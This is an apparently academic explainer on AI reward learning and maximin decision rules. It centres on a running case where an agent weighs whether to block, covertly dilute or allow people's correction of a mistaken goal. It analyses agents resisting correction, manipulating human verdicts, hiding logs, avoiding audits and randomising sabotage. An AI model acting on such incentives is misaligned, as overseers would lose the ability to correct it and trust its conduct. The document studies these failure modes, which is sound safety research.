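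Theorem 4 shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. It also shows that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes' environments also produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the same policies are optimal for both.

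The converse does not rule out bad behaviour. Since the optimal policies match, the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process also leads the agent to swap the rewards and lose. The construction works by inventing suitable reward functions. In the career example with four equally likely combinations, if both parents would say "banker", the counterpart's reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. An agent can therefore satisfy the formal definition while learning about something that nobody would recognise as the right goal.

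### Accepting a loss on every candidate

Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking yields 10 and medicine 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 on both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the mother is the worse action by both functions, since it scores 9 instead of 10 by the banker function and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor function.

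An agent that maximizes the probability-weighted sum with fixed credences would never choose an option that is worse under every candidate utility function, because that option also has a lower sum. A riggable learner can choose such an option because its action also changes the weights, so it compares a banker's score for one action with a doctor's score for the other.

Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable learner never accepts a sure loss on all its reward functions in this way. Not every riggable learner does, but by Theorem 7, each would accept one under some relabelling of its reward functions. The relabelling replaces each function with another while preserving weighted averages.

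They also ran the career example on a small grid using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Money lies one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. The father is one step away, the mother two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until it asks someone, the ordinary agent gives each career a probability of one half. The mother's answer is correct by stipulation. A second, *counterfactual* agent pursues whichever career she would name if asked, whether or not it asks her.

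| Expected answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

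In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to hear her answer because only the spoken answer counts. Going straight to the money would have scored higher under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent knows that both parents favour medicine, so it avoids them. The simulations are very small and the correct answer is fixed by assumption, so they show that these incentives exist but not how often a realistic system would have them.

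Less obviously faulty rules can be riggable too. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, describes an AI trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It faces two guards, one truthful and one lying. Its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is 99 per cent sure, accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It can stop investigating, or force the guard to say "death" before it becomes 99 per cent sure.

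### What an uninfluenceable learner can still do

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the function that the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing, because a forged message is no evidence about what the person would have written.

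This protection conflicts with correction. People may discover that v3 is a mistake only by watching the agent act on it. If they had never switched the agent on, they would have written v3 in the envelope, so their later objection doesn't count. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A correction is a modification of this kind, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle much more in advance.

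The definitions also concern how the agent learns, but people's beliefs can matter to it for other reasons. A commenter on the introductory post describes a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. If the agent assumes that its actions cannot change which reward function is right, its learning is unriggable, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter suggests adding constraints that treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

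The same gap appears in the running case when the people's decision carries information. With a credence of 0.7 in v3 and an even chance that the people wrongly remove a correct v3, letting them decide scored 5.2. If the agent can persuade them to keep v3 regardless of the evidence, they build a successor that serves v3 alone, which scores 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. The agent learns nothing from a verdict it produced, so its credence stays at 0.7. It steers the people because they control the successor, so conservation of expected ethics does not prevent the steering.

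*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines observation interference, which covers part of this behaviour. An action interferes with observation if it gives the human a less informative signal than another action with the same effects on the state and the immediate reward. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone could produce it by randomly scrambling the other. Deleting a log that reveals v3's faults would qualify if the agent could have done the same work and kept the log. Persuading people with selected true facts is harder to classify, because it may leave them with more information than silence would.

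### When the agent can change what people value

The two-adviser example assumes that the correct utility function is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The AI *influences* the person if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

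In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Theorem 1 gives a more general condition for models with two reward functions and a one-way, predictable change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI with a long enough planning horizon will cause the change. Shorter horizons don't reliably prevent this, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises reward immediately and does its damage later.

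Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an AI and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Ignores their earlier objections entirely |
| Initial reward | The person as they started | Can lock in their first preferences |
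| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improving how they develop, and may still invite influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody selects | Requires a contested choice of function |
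| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Evaluating everything by a person's initial preferences does not remove an AI's incentive to influence that person. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

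ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, first keeps only the policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. From these it selects one for which no other remaining policy scores higher under some functions without scoring lower under others. As an analogy, the three candidates in the running case can stand in for the reachable reward functions, and shutting down for inaction. The first step then rules out B and E, because both score below S under v1 and v2. But it leaves A and the dilution policy, C, and the second step eliminates neither if the agent can't randomise. Comparing policies with inaction therefore prevents open blocking here but doesn't secure a full correction.

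Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical model, with the same numbers, could describe influence that seems desirable, such as Bob learning to enjoy something worthwhile. A formal test of whether the agent has changed people's minds therefore can't always distinguish manipulation from teaching.

A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), uses *meta-preferences*, which are a person's preferences about how their own preferences may change. The system estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it. Meta-preferences limit the policies it may use, including how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. People could then permit teaching and forbid manipulation even when the two score the same on other measures. But a system that can influence preferences might also influence meta-preferences, so the limits need protection from steering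 too.

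## Maximin over the candidate utility functions

The probability-weighted sum needs a credence for every candidate, and a badly chosen credence can lead the agent to block a correction or to act on a mistaken candidate alone. *Maximin* needs no credences. For each policy, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any candidate assigns to it, then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest. Designers can use the rule even under *Knightian uncertainty*, where they know the possibilities but have no probabilities for them.

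The post *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, whose comments inspired the running case, applies this rule to an AI that should change the world as little as possible. *Low impact*, an online article, illustrates the general idea with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron. A low-impact agent would try to fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible. Other researchers have tried to measure impact directly. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an AI maximises a utility function while minimising a penalty for its effect on the world, so its designers must decide how much weight to give each. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, also look for a general definition of low impact that should restrain even a very powerful AI. Maximin needs no such definition, because it restricts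 only those effects that lower some candidate's score.

### The formula and the status-quo zero

Let V be the set of candidates, each with a fixed unit and zero, and let X be the outcome. The agent chooses the policy π that solves

argmax_π min_{v ∈ V} E[v(X) | O; π]

O stands for observations that the programmers build in to tell the agent which universe it is in. Suppose the agent thought it was equally likely to be in our universe or another one. It could specialise, serving v1 alone here and v2 alone there, which would score 8 for the favoured candidate and 0 for the other in each universe. Or it could compromise in both universes and score 3 for each candidate. Averaged over the two universes, specialising gives each candidate 4, so maximin would prefer it, and v2 would get nothing in our universe. Conditioning on O confines the calculation to our universe, where the lowest score is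 0 for specialising and 3 for the compromise, so maximin prefers the compromise.

Because maximin compares numbers across candidates, it matters where each candidate has its zero. The post sets every candidate's zero at what that candidate expects if the agent shuts down at once:

E[v(X) | O; π = shutdown] = 0 for every v in V

With this *status-quo zero*, shutting down scores 0 under every candidate. The agent therefore never picks a policy that scores below 0 under any candidate, because shutting down would have a higher minimum score. Expected utility under each candidate is thus at least as high as if the agent had shut itself down.

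Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same worst-case reasoning, though not necessarily the same zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *reward-robust* learning, in which the agent assumes that the unknown reward function lies in a given set and looks for the policy whose lowest score across that set is highest. Its result applies to convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members. Adding all the weighted averages of v1, v2 and v3 to the candidate set would not change what maximin chooses, since an average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it. For the same reason, the guarantee also protects a successor that serves a mixture of v1 and v2, even if that mixture is not a candidate.

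### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee concerns what the agent expects, given O. Suppose a plan raises v1 by 4 if a certain bridge is sound and lowers it by 2 if not. An agent that considers both cases equally likely expects a gain of 1. If the designers know the bridge is unsound, they expect a loss of 2, and the guarantee is worthless to them. The post's author therefore wants O to contain everything the designers know. But people can't write down everything they remember, and even if they could, an agent that reasons imperfectly might fail to use it.

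The agent must also estimate how things would go without it. This involves questions that are hard even for a good reasoner with all the facts, such as how likely people are to build a safe AI by themselves.

The rule may also not permit anything useful. If the set contains both a candidate v and its negative, −v, any policy that raises the expected value of v lowers that of −v by the same amount. The agent can then choose only among policies that leave the expected value of v unchanged, and shutting down may be the only one. Two candidates that disagree about most things will also leave the agent few options, even if they are not exact opposites.

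The author accepts this possibility because an agent that only shuts down at least does no harm by any candidate's standard. But such an agent is useless, so designers have a reason to keep the candidate set small.

### Learning without a prior

A maximin agent can also learn which candidate is correct, because this affects what the agent is likely to observe. To allow for such learning, the post changes the formula to

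argmax_π min_{v ∈ V} E[v(X) | O; π, v]

The rule now evaluates each candidate on the assumption that it is the correct one. This resembles frequentist statistics, in which a statistician checks how well a procedure would perform under each hypothesis without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses.

In the post's example, there are two candidates and three possible outcomes:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
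|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| v2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Without any evidence, the agent chooses the compromise x3, which scores 3 under both candidates. Choosing between x1 and x2 by coin toss would score only 2.5 on average. Suppose the agent first receives a signal that points to the correct candidate 75 per cent of the time. If it chooses x1 when the signal points to v1 and x2 when it points to v2, it scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average, whichever candidate is correct. Under maximin, the agent therefore chooses this policy over the compromise, as it would for any signal that is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

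An agent that uses the weighted sum may ignore the same signal. If it starts with a credence of 0.9 in v1 and the signal points to v2, its credence in v1 falls to 0.75. Then x1 scores 3.75 and x3 scores 3, so it chooses x1 whatever the signal is. If v2 is correct, this agent always scores 0, while the maximin agent averages 3.75. The maximin agent also averages 3.75 if v1 is correct, which is less than the 5 that the weighted-sum agent scores.

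However, the agent learns nothing from the signal if O contains so much about people that the agent can work out how likely each signal is without considering which candidate is correct. O then *screens off* the candidates from the signal. If each signal has a probability of one half under both candidates, following it scores 2.5 and the agent goes back to the compromise. So the guarantee requires a detailed O, which can prevent the agent from learning. The author did not see a clear way to have both the guarantee and the learning.

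### The ensemble stability problem

The "Ensemble Stability" comment behind the running case raises two objections to maximin. The first is that it gives the agent an incentive, which the case illustrates, to stop people from building its successor or to modify that successor. The second is about zero points. If one candidate's numbers lie far below the others', an agent using maximin will devote its attention and resources to that candidate and neglect the rest.

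*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which has contributors from the Future of Life Institute, lists a problem with the same name. It asks whether some ways of combining several goals and ethical systems guarantee that any successor will respect the same objectives. The survey is concerned with keeping good goals stable while an AI improves itself, whereas the comment is about the case where one of the goals is a mistake. In that case, an agent that made sure every successor kept all of its goals would be sabotaging correction.

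The post answers both objections with the status-quo zero. People designing another AI are part of the status quo, so each candidate's zero already includes whatever that AI would achieve. A maximin agent therefore won't do anything worse for the later AI's values than what would normally happen. The post makes an exception for cases where the later AI's utility function isn't in the agent's set.

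On the second objection, the author says that a shared zero at the status quo mostly prevents the crowding out. One candidate might still be much harder to raise above zero than the others, and the agent would then put more effort into it.

### The running case without a common zero

The table gives each policy's lowest score across v1, v2 and v3, first with the running case's original numbers and then after subtracting 10 from every score under v3.

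| Policy | Lowest score, original numbers | Lowest score, v3 lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A: allow and help | 0 | −10 |
| B: block | 5 | −5 |
| C: dilute | 1 | −9 |
| S: shut down | 0 | −10 |
| E: serve v3 alone | 0 | −2 |

With the original numbers, the agent blocks the correction, because B is the only policy that scores substantially under every candidate. Randomising wouldn't help. No policy's average score under v1 and v3 is more than 5, so no lottery can score above 5 under both.

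Lowering v3 by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but it makes the agent serve v3 alone. The agent switches from B to E once the reduction exceeds 5. If the agent can randomise, it shifts gradually, moving an eighth of its probability from blocking to serving v3 alone for each unit of the reduction, until at 8 units it only serves v3.

Raising v3 has the opposite effect. If the designers add more than 4 to v3's scores, the agent switches from blocking to diluting, and if they add more than 6.5, it allows the correction and helps. An arbitrary choice of zero point can therefore lead the agent to do anything from cooperating fully to abandoning v1 and v2 completely.

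The weighted sum doesn't have this problem. Adding a constant to v3 changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same.

jimrandomh had made a related complaint about the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks societies by how well off their worst-off member is. The complaint was that if nobody could stop the most tortured person's suffering, but torturing everyone else would make that person feel a little better, the principle would recommend it. One reader replied that Rawls was discussing the distribution of resources and did not allow appeals to equality to override basic liberties. This is a fair defence of Rawls, but it relies on a second principle that takes priority over maximin. The formula for candidate utility functions has no second principle, so a candidate far below the rest determines the choice however little the agent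 can do for it.

### The running case with the status-quo zero

Shutting down scores 6 under v1 and v2 and 0 under v3. Subtracting these from each column gives the scores relative to the status quo:

| Policy | v1 | v2 | v3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: allow and help | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: block | −1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| C: dilute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| S: shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: serve v3 alone | −6 | −6 | 8 | −6 |

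The agent can no longer choose B with certainty, because B has lower utility than shutting down under both v1 and v2. Adding a constant to v3 also no longer makes a difference, because setting the status quo to zero cancels it. The author's replies succeed to this extent.

But if the agent must choose a single policy, it chooses C, under which it lets people build their successor but slips some of v3 into it. Of the two kinds of sabotage in the first objection, the status-quo zero rules out preventing the successor but not modifying it. The author's reply is still true as stated, because the later AI's values score 6.5 under C, more than the 6 they would have scored without the agent. But people are 1.5 units worse off than under A, where the agent helps and leaves their successor alone.

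The agent's help with the successor is worth 2 units to v1 and 2 to v2. Those units are a surplus over the status quo, and the guarantee doesn't restrict how the agent uses a surplus. A gives all of it to v1 and v2. A's lowest score is therefore its 0 on v3, so maximin ranks A no higher than shutting down, and below any policy that gives every candidate even a small gain.

The agent's estimate of what people can do without it also matters. Suppose it underestimates by 2 units what any successor built by people will achieve for v1 and v2, with or without its help. It then expects 4 from shutting down, 6 from A and 4.5 from C, while B still scores 5. Relative to its mistaken status quo, B is worth 1 to v1 and v2 and C only 0.5, so the agent blocks the correction. It does so whenever it underestimates people by more than 1.5 units. It believes it is keeping the guarantee, although v1 and v2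 actually end up one unit below the true status quo.

### Lotteries bring some blocking back

The status-quo zero excludes certain blocking, but it does not exclude a chance of blocking. If the agent chooses A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, v1 and v2 each get

0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25

and v3 gets 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. The lowest score is therefore 1.25, well above C's 0.5.

No other lottery does better. We can check this by giving v3 a weight of 0.375 and dividing the remaining 0.625 between v1 and v2. The weighted sums for A and B are then both 1.25, and those for C, S and E are lower, so any lottery has a weighted sum of at most 1.25. A lottery's lowest score cannot exceed its weighted sum, so it is also at most 1.25.

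The weight of 0.375 is also the credence in v3 at which an agent using the weighted sum is indifferent between allowing and blocking the correction. So the maximin agent acts as if its credence in v3 were 0.375, whatever the evidence about v3. An agent using the weighted sum with a credence of 0.05 in v3 would allow the correction.

The guarantee holds for the lottery as a whole, before the agent draws. One time in four, the agent draws B and people get no successor. They then have 5 units under v1 and v2 instead of the 6 they would have had without the agent.

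The agent can run a lottery without a special randomising device, because its policy can depend on future observations. For example, it could decide to block the correction if the last two digits of a sensor reading fall below 25. Designers who wanted to forbid lotteries would have to ban the use of every observation that is unrelated to the decision and that the agent can't predict.

The probability of blocking rises with the value of the agent's help. If its help were worth 4 units under v1 and v2 instead of 2, the agent would block 40 per cent of the time under the best lottery. A more useful agent creates a larger surplus, and the maximin rule uses part of it to raise utility under the erroneous candidate.

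The sabotage can take a different form if dilution lowers v1 and v2 by less. Suppose the agent can give v3 its one unit while lowering v1 and v2 by only 0.2 compared with A. Under the best lottery, the agent then dilutes the correction about 88 per cent of the time and blocks it the rest of the time. Every candidate gets about 1.47, and people never get a successor free of v3.

### A candidate that is hard to raise

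The status-quo zero fixes each candidate's zero but not its unit. Multiplying v3's scores by 10 gives it more influence under the weighted sum but less under maximin with lotteries. Blocking is then worth 50 to v3, so a small chance of it is enough to bring v3 level with the others, and the agent blocks only about 3.8 per cent of the time. If v3's scores are divided by 10 instead, blocking is worth 0.5 to v3, and the agent blocks about 57 per cent of the time.

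The remaining problem is that maximin gives more resources to a candidate that is hard to raise above zero. The designers could fix the units with one of the normalisation methods, but a candidate may also be wrong because it values something the agent can barely provide. If a faulty function gains only 0.01 from an enormous effort, the agent would devote most of its resources to that function, provided the others stay above that low level.

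The commenter suggested a rule that starts closer to a sum and approaches maximin only as the agent's resources grow without limit. Someone else asked whether a soft minimum, a smoothed version of the lowest score, would help.

### Choosing a different baseline

Shutdown is only one possible baseline. In an appendix, *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), which concerns rules for deciding whom to treat, shows that maximin's baseline depends on the utility assigned to not treating someone. If that utility is always zero, maximin minimises the worst loss compared with treating nobody. If it instead mirrors the gain or loss that treatment would have brought, maximin minimises the worst loss compared with treating everybody. Designers who choose this utility are therefore also choosing the baseline, perhaps without realising it.

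The same happens in the running case. If each candidate's zero is set at its score for A, then A scores 0 on every candidate and every other policy scores below 0 on both v1 and v2. The agent therefore allows the correction and helps, and no lottery can improve on this. If each zero is set at the candidate's score for B, every other policy scores below 0 on at least one candidate, so the agent blocks the correction.

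In general, maximin selects the baseline unless some policy or lottery improves on it under every candidate. If the baseline is shutting down, such improvements are possible because the agent can do useful work, and v3 then gets a share. Setting the baseline at A rules them out, but the designers would have to specify in advance what counts as honest help with a correction. If they could do that reliably, they might not need maximin to get it.

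### An omitted truth

The author's exception is serious. Suppose the correct utility function is v4, which the agent has never considered, and add a policy D to the running case. Relative to shutting down, D scores 2.5 under v1, 2.5 under v2, 3 under v3 and −100 under v4. Its lowest score under the known candidates is 2.5, so maximin chooses it over every other policy and every lottery. The guarantee holds for all three candidates, but D is disastrous under the correct function.

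The weighted sum does no better here. D beats A at every credence, and it is the best policy overall when the credence in v3 is below about 0.63. But designers may expect more from maximin because it is meant to protect against the worst case, although it covers only the worst case among the candidate utility functions.

Adding v4 to the set would exclude D. The designers could go further and include as many candidates as they can think of, but each addition can only lower the best available minimum or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is then taken over one more function. With the status-quo zero, this best minimum can't fall below 0, but at 0 the agent has no reason to do anything.

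This can happen quickly in the running case. If the designers add −v3 to the set, any policy with positive value under v3 scores below zero under −v3. This excludes B, C, E and every lottery that includes any of them. The agent is left with A and S, which tie at 0. If the designers also add −v1, A scores −2 and only shutting down remains.

The first of these additions prevents sabotage on behalf of v3, but the designers would need to know which candidate is erroneous to add its negative, and they could then just remove that candidate. If they don't know and add the negative of every candidate, they get an agent that only switches off. Under maximin, designers don't have to choose credences, but they still have to decide which utility functions to include in the set, and this decision determines both how safe the agent is and how much it can do.

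### When the correction is evidence

In the informative version of the running case, people wrongly remove a correct v3 with probability e. The probability of each verdict then depends on which candidate is right, so the learning formula applies.

This comparison includes only A and B and uses the original numbers. Blocking scores 5 whichever utility function is correct. Letting people decide scores 8 if v1 or v2 is correct and 8(1 − e) if v3 is correct. Its lowest score is therefore 8(1 − e), so maximin allows the correction while e is below 0.375, whatever the agent's credence in v3.

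This makes maximin stricter than the weighted sum, under which the agent defers while pe is below 0.375, where p is its credence in v3. If p is 0.2 and e is 0.5, pe is 0.1, so an agent using the weighted sum defers. A maximin agent blocks, because maximin assigns letting people decide a value of only 4. However, an error in its credences can't make a maximin agent resist people it knows are reliable.

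If people also keep an erroneous v3 with probability f, and the successor then serves v3 alone, letting them decide scores 8(1 − f) when v1 or v2 is correct. Maximin then favors letting them decide only if both error rates are below 0.375. The weighted sum averages the two rates, so a low rate of one error can make up for a high rate of the other.

The status-quo zero makes the agent more willing to defer. Suppose that people would reach the same verdict without the agent's help, and would then score 6 if the candidate they serve is correct. Relative to shutting down, letting them decide with the agent's help scores 2 if v1 or v2 is correct and 2(1 − e) if v3 is. Blocking scores −1 if v1 or v2 is correct. An agent that can't randomise therefore prefers to defer at any error rate. If the agent can randomise, the threshold is again an error rate of 0.375. Below it, blocking is worse than deferring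 whichever candidate is correct, so the agent never blocks. Above it, the agent blocks with probability 1/4, however unreliable people are.

This result is better than the one for uninformative correction, but it compares only two policies and, as with the weighted sum, depends on the agent's own estimate of e.

### Adding a task

An agent that only avoids losses has little reason to do any particular job. The post therefore adds a term for a task that the designers want done, represented by a utility function u:

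argmax_π ( ε·E[u(X) | O; π, u] + min_{v ∈ V} E[v(X) | O; π, v] )

The small positive number ε determines how much the task counts. The idea comes from Armstrong's design for a *satisficer*, an agent that pursues a goal conservatively instead of as far as possible.

The extra term weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If u is also 0 at the status quo, shutting down scores 0 in total, so the chosen policy must score at least 0. No candidate utility can then fall below 0 by more than ε times the expected gain in u. With an ε of 0.1 and a maximum expected gain of 8, the largest possible loss is 0.8.

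In the running case, the designers face an awkward choice of ε. Suppose the correction carries no information, with the status-quo zero and no lotteries. If u is v1, the agent switches from dilution to honest help once ε exceeds one third. If u is v3, it switches from dilution to open blocking once ε exceeds 0.375. With an ε of 0.5, the correction therefore goes through if the designers picked a good task and fails if they picked the erroneous candidate. With a small ε, the agent dilutes in both cases.

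The author hoped that this design would also respond to a shutdown button. Suppose people press the button with probability 0.1 if u is the correct function and 0.9 if some other candidate is. Whether or not they press it, pursuing u would raise u by 5 and lower the lowest candidate by 1. With an ε of 0.1, pursuing u when nobody presses the button adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 to the task term and lowers the lowest candidate's expected utility by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Pursuing u after a press as well would add 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.05 to the task term and lower the lowest candidate's expected utility by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent therefore works on u unless the button is pressed, and stops if it is.

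This depends on the designers having told the agent, correctly, that a press is evidence against u. The agent must also be unable to predict the press from O without considering which function is right, because otherwise the agent learns nothing from the press.

Even when both conditions are met, an agent that stops pursuing u need not shut down, because its earlier work may have lowered the scores of some candidates. Suppose v1 and v2 stand at 1 and v3 at −0.5 when somebody presses the button. If the agent shuts down, the lowest score stays at −0.5. If it first raises v3 to 0, and in doing so lowers v1 and v2 to 0.25, the lowest score becomes 0. Maximin favours this repair, which in the running case could mean slipping some of v3 into the successor.

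The author thinks this could be quite dangerous. The bound on losses still applies, but it relies on the agent's own calculations, and people may have pressed the button because they no longer trust those calculations. A commenter points out that Armstrong's satisficer wasn't specifically meant to be easy to shut down. It should stop if people go to great lengths to stop it, but a separate mechanism would be needed to make it respond dependably to the button.

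## When a maximin agent prefers not to learn

Good's theorem guarantees that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold. A maximin agent has no such guarantee, and may accept a loss to avoid an observation, including people's review of its work.

### Maximin with a set of probabilities

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler describe an agent with one utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. The agent values an act f at

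J(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P ∈ C }

and picks the act with the highest value. This rule is *maxmin expected utility*, which statisticians call *Γ-maximin*. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares it to a game against nature, in which nature picks the distribution that is worst for the agent.

Maximin over candidate utility functions is a special case. The states are "v1 is correct", "v2 is correct" and so on, and C contains every possible assignment of credences. The lowest possible weighted average of several numbers is the smallest of them, so J is the lowest expected utility across the candidates.

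A smaller C gives a rule between maximin and the probability-weighted sum. Suppose that in the running case, with its original numbers, C contains all credences in v3 from 0.1 to 0.3. Allowing the correction has its lowest score at 0.3, which is 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. Blocking scores 5, so the agent allows the correction. If C extends to 0.5, the lowest score for allowing falls to 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the agent blocks the correction.

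Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from axioms about preferences, one of which weakens the independence axiom. Under full independence, an agent that prefers f to g also prefers a lottery between f and any third act h to the same lottery between g and h. *Certainty-independence* requires this only when h is constant, with the same outcome in every state. Another axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires an agent that is indifferent between two acts to find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as a complete and transitive ordering, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences fit the formula for some set C.

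*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) reports a related comparison by John Milnor for agents with no probabilities over states. Maximin and equal weighting of all states both reject any option that is worse than another in every state, and neither depends on how the states are labelled. Adding a constant to every option's utility in one state can change the choice under maximin but not under equal weighting, which is why lowering v3's scores by 10 made the maximin agent switch from blocking the correction to serving v3 alone. Equal weighting, however, is sensitive to how finely the states are divided, which doesn't affect maximin. In the running case, equal weighting allows the correction if v1 and v2 count as two candidates. If they count as one because they agree on every policy, v3's weight rises from a third to a half and the agent blocks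 the correction.

### A coin the agent would rather not see

The following example is invented for illustration. An agent has two candidates and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent has a fair coin and a machine that brings about x1 if the coin lands heads and x2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, using the machine has an expected utility of 0.5 under both candidate utility functions, so the maximin agent prefers it to the compromise.

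Now suppose the agent sees the coin land heads and can still stop the machine. Letting the machine continue would bring about x1, which scores 0 under v2. The compromise scores at least 0.4, so the agent stops the machine. It would do the same after tails. An agent that foresees this expects 0.4 if it looks at the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to avoid looking.

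The coin toss gives no evidence about which candidate is correct. If an agent uses the weighted sum with equal credences, it values x1 and x2 at 0.5 each before and after the toss, so looking does not make it worse off.

The maximin agent's behaviour violates independence. It prefers the compromise to x1, by 0.4 to 0. But mixing each option with x2 in an even lottery reverses the preference, because the lottery with x1 scores 0.5 and the lottery with the compromise scores only 0.2. Certainty-independence permits this because x2 does not have the same value under both candidates. In the game against nature, nature must first choose between v1 and v2 without knowing how the coin will land. But once the agent has seen heads, it evaluates x1 as if nature could choose v2 in response.

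The example depends on having only one coin. If the agent could let an unseen second coin control the machine, it would get back to 0.5 and have no reason to avoid seeing the first. Extra coins don't help if the agent sees them all while it can still intervene, because it would choose the compromise after seeing the last one. The agent needs at least one random event whose result it learns too late to intervene.

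### How the observations O affect the plan

In *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, the agent evaluates policies given O, the observations the programmers build in. If O doesn't include the result of the toss, the agent can plan for both results and guarantee 0.5. If O includes "heads", it chooses the compromise.

Programmers who know how the coin landed have a good reason to include the result. If it landed heads and v2 is correct, x1 is worth nothing to them, even though its average over both results is 0.5. The same reasoning ruled out having the agent serve v1 in our universe and v2 in another, because that plan amounts to following a coin whose result the designers already know.

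If the agent adds each new observation to O and recalculates, it may reverse its own plans. If O stays fixed from the start, the agent can keep to its plan, but the guarantee is then based only on what the designers knew at that time.

### When the information is a review by people

In the running case with the status-quo zero, the agent's best lottery was to allow the correction with probability 3/4 and block it with probability 1/4. This guaranteed an expected gain of 1.25 for every candidate. Suppose the agent has only one random draw, and an audit after the draw but before the agent acts tells it the result. The lowest score is then 0 for allowing the correction, −1 for blocking it and 0.5 for dilution, so the agent slips some of v3 into the successor whatever it drew.

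The audit therefore lowers the agent's guarantee from 1.25 to 0.5, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.75 to prevent it. This happens even though the agent's set of candidate utility functions is complete and each one is written down correctly. The audit also leaves people worse off unless they can stop the dilution, because without the audit they would have had a three-in-four chance of honest help.

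A review that provides evidence about v3 creates a different problem. Suppose people always remove v3 if it is wrong, and also remove it with probability e = 0.2 if it is correct. With the original numbers, if the agent can only allow or block, letting people decide has a lowest score of 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. Blocking scores 5, so the agent plans to accept their decision.

The people then announce that they will remove v3, and the agent can still block. If v3 is correct, the announcement is a mistake and allowing the correction scores 0. That is now the lowest score for allowing, so the agent blocks. It would do this for any e above zero, even one in a million, because maximin ignores how unlikely the mistake is. An agent using the weighted sum with a prior credence of 0.5 in v3 allows the correction as long as e is below 0.6.

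If the maximin agent foresees that it will block, the review guarantees it only 5, the same as blocking from the start. It then has a reason to prevent the review if holding it would reduce utility even slightly. But it would give up as much as 1.4 in utility to have people's decision take effect before it could intervene. An agent that maximises expected utility has the opposite preferences when people are fallible. It never objects to hearing their verdict if listening doesn't itself reduce utility, but it may refuse to be bound by it. Designers of a maximin agent would therefore do better to have corrections take effect automatically than to present them to the agent as advice.

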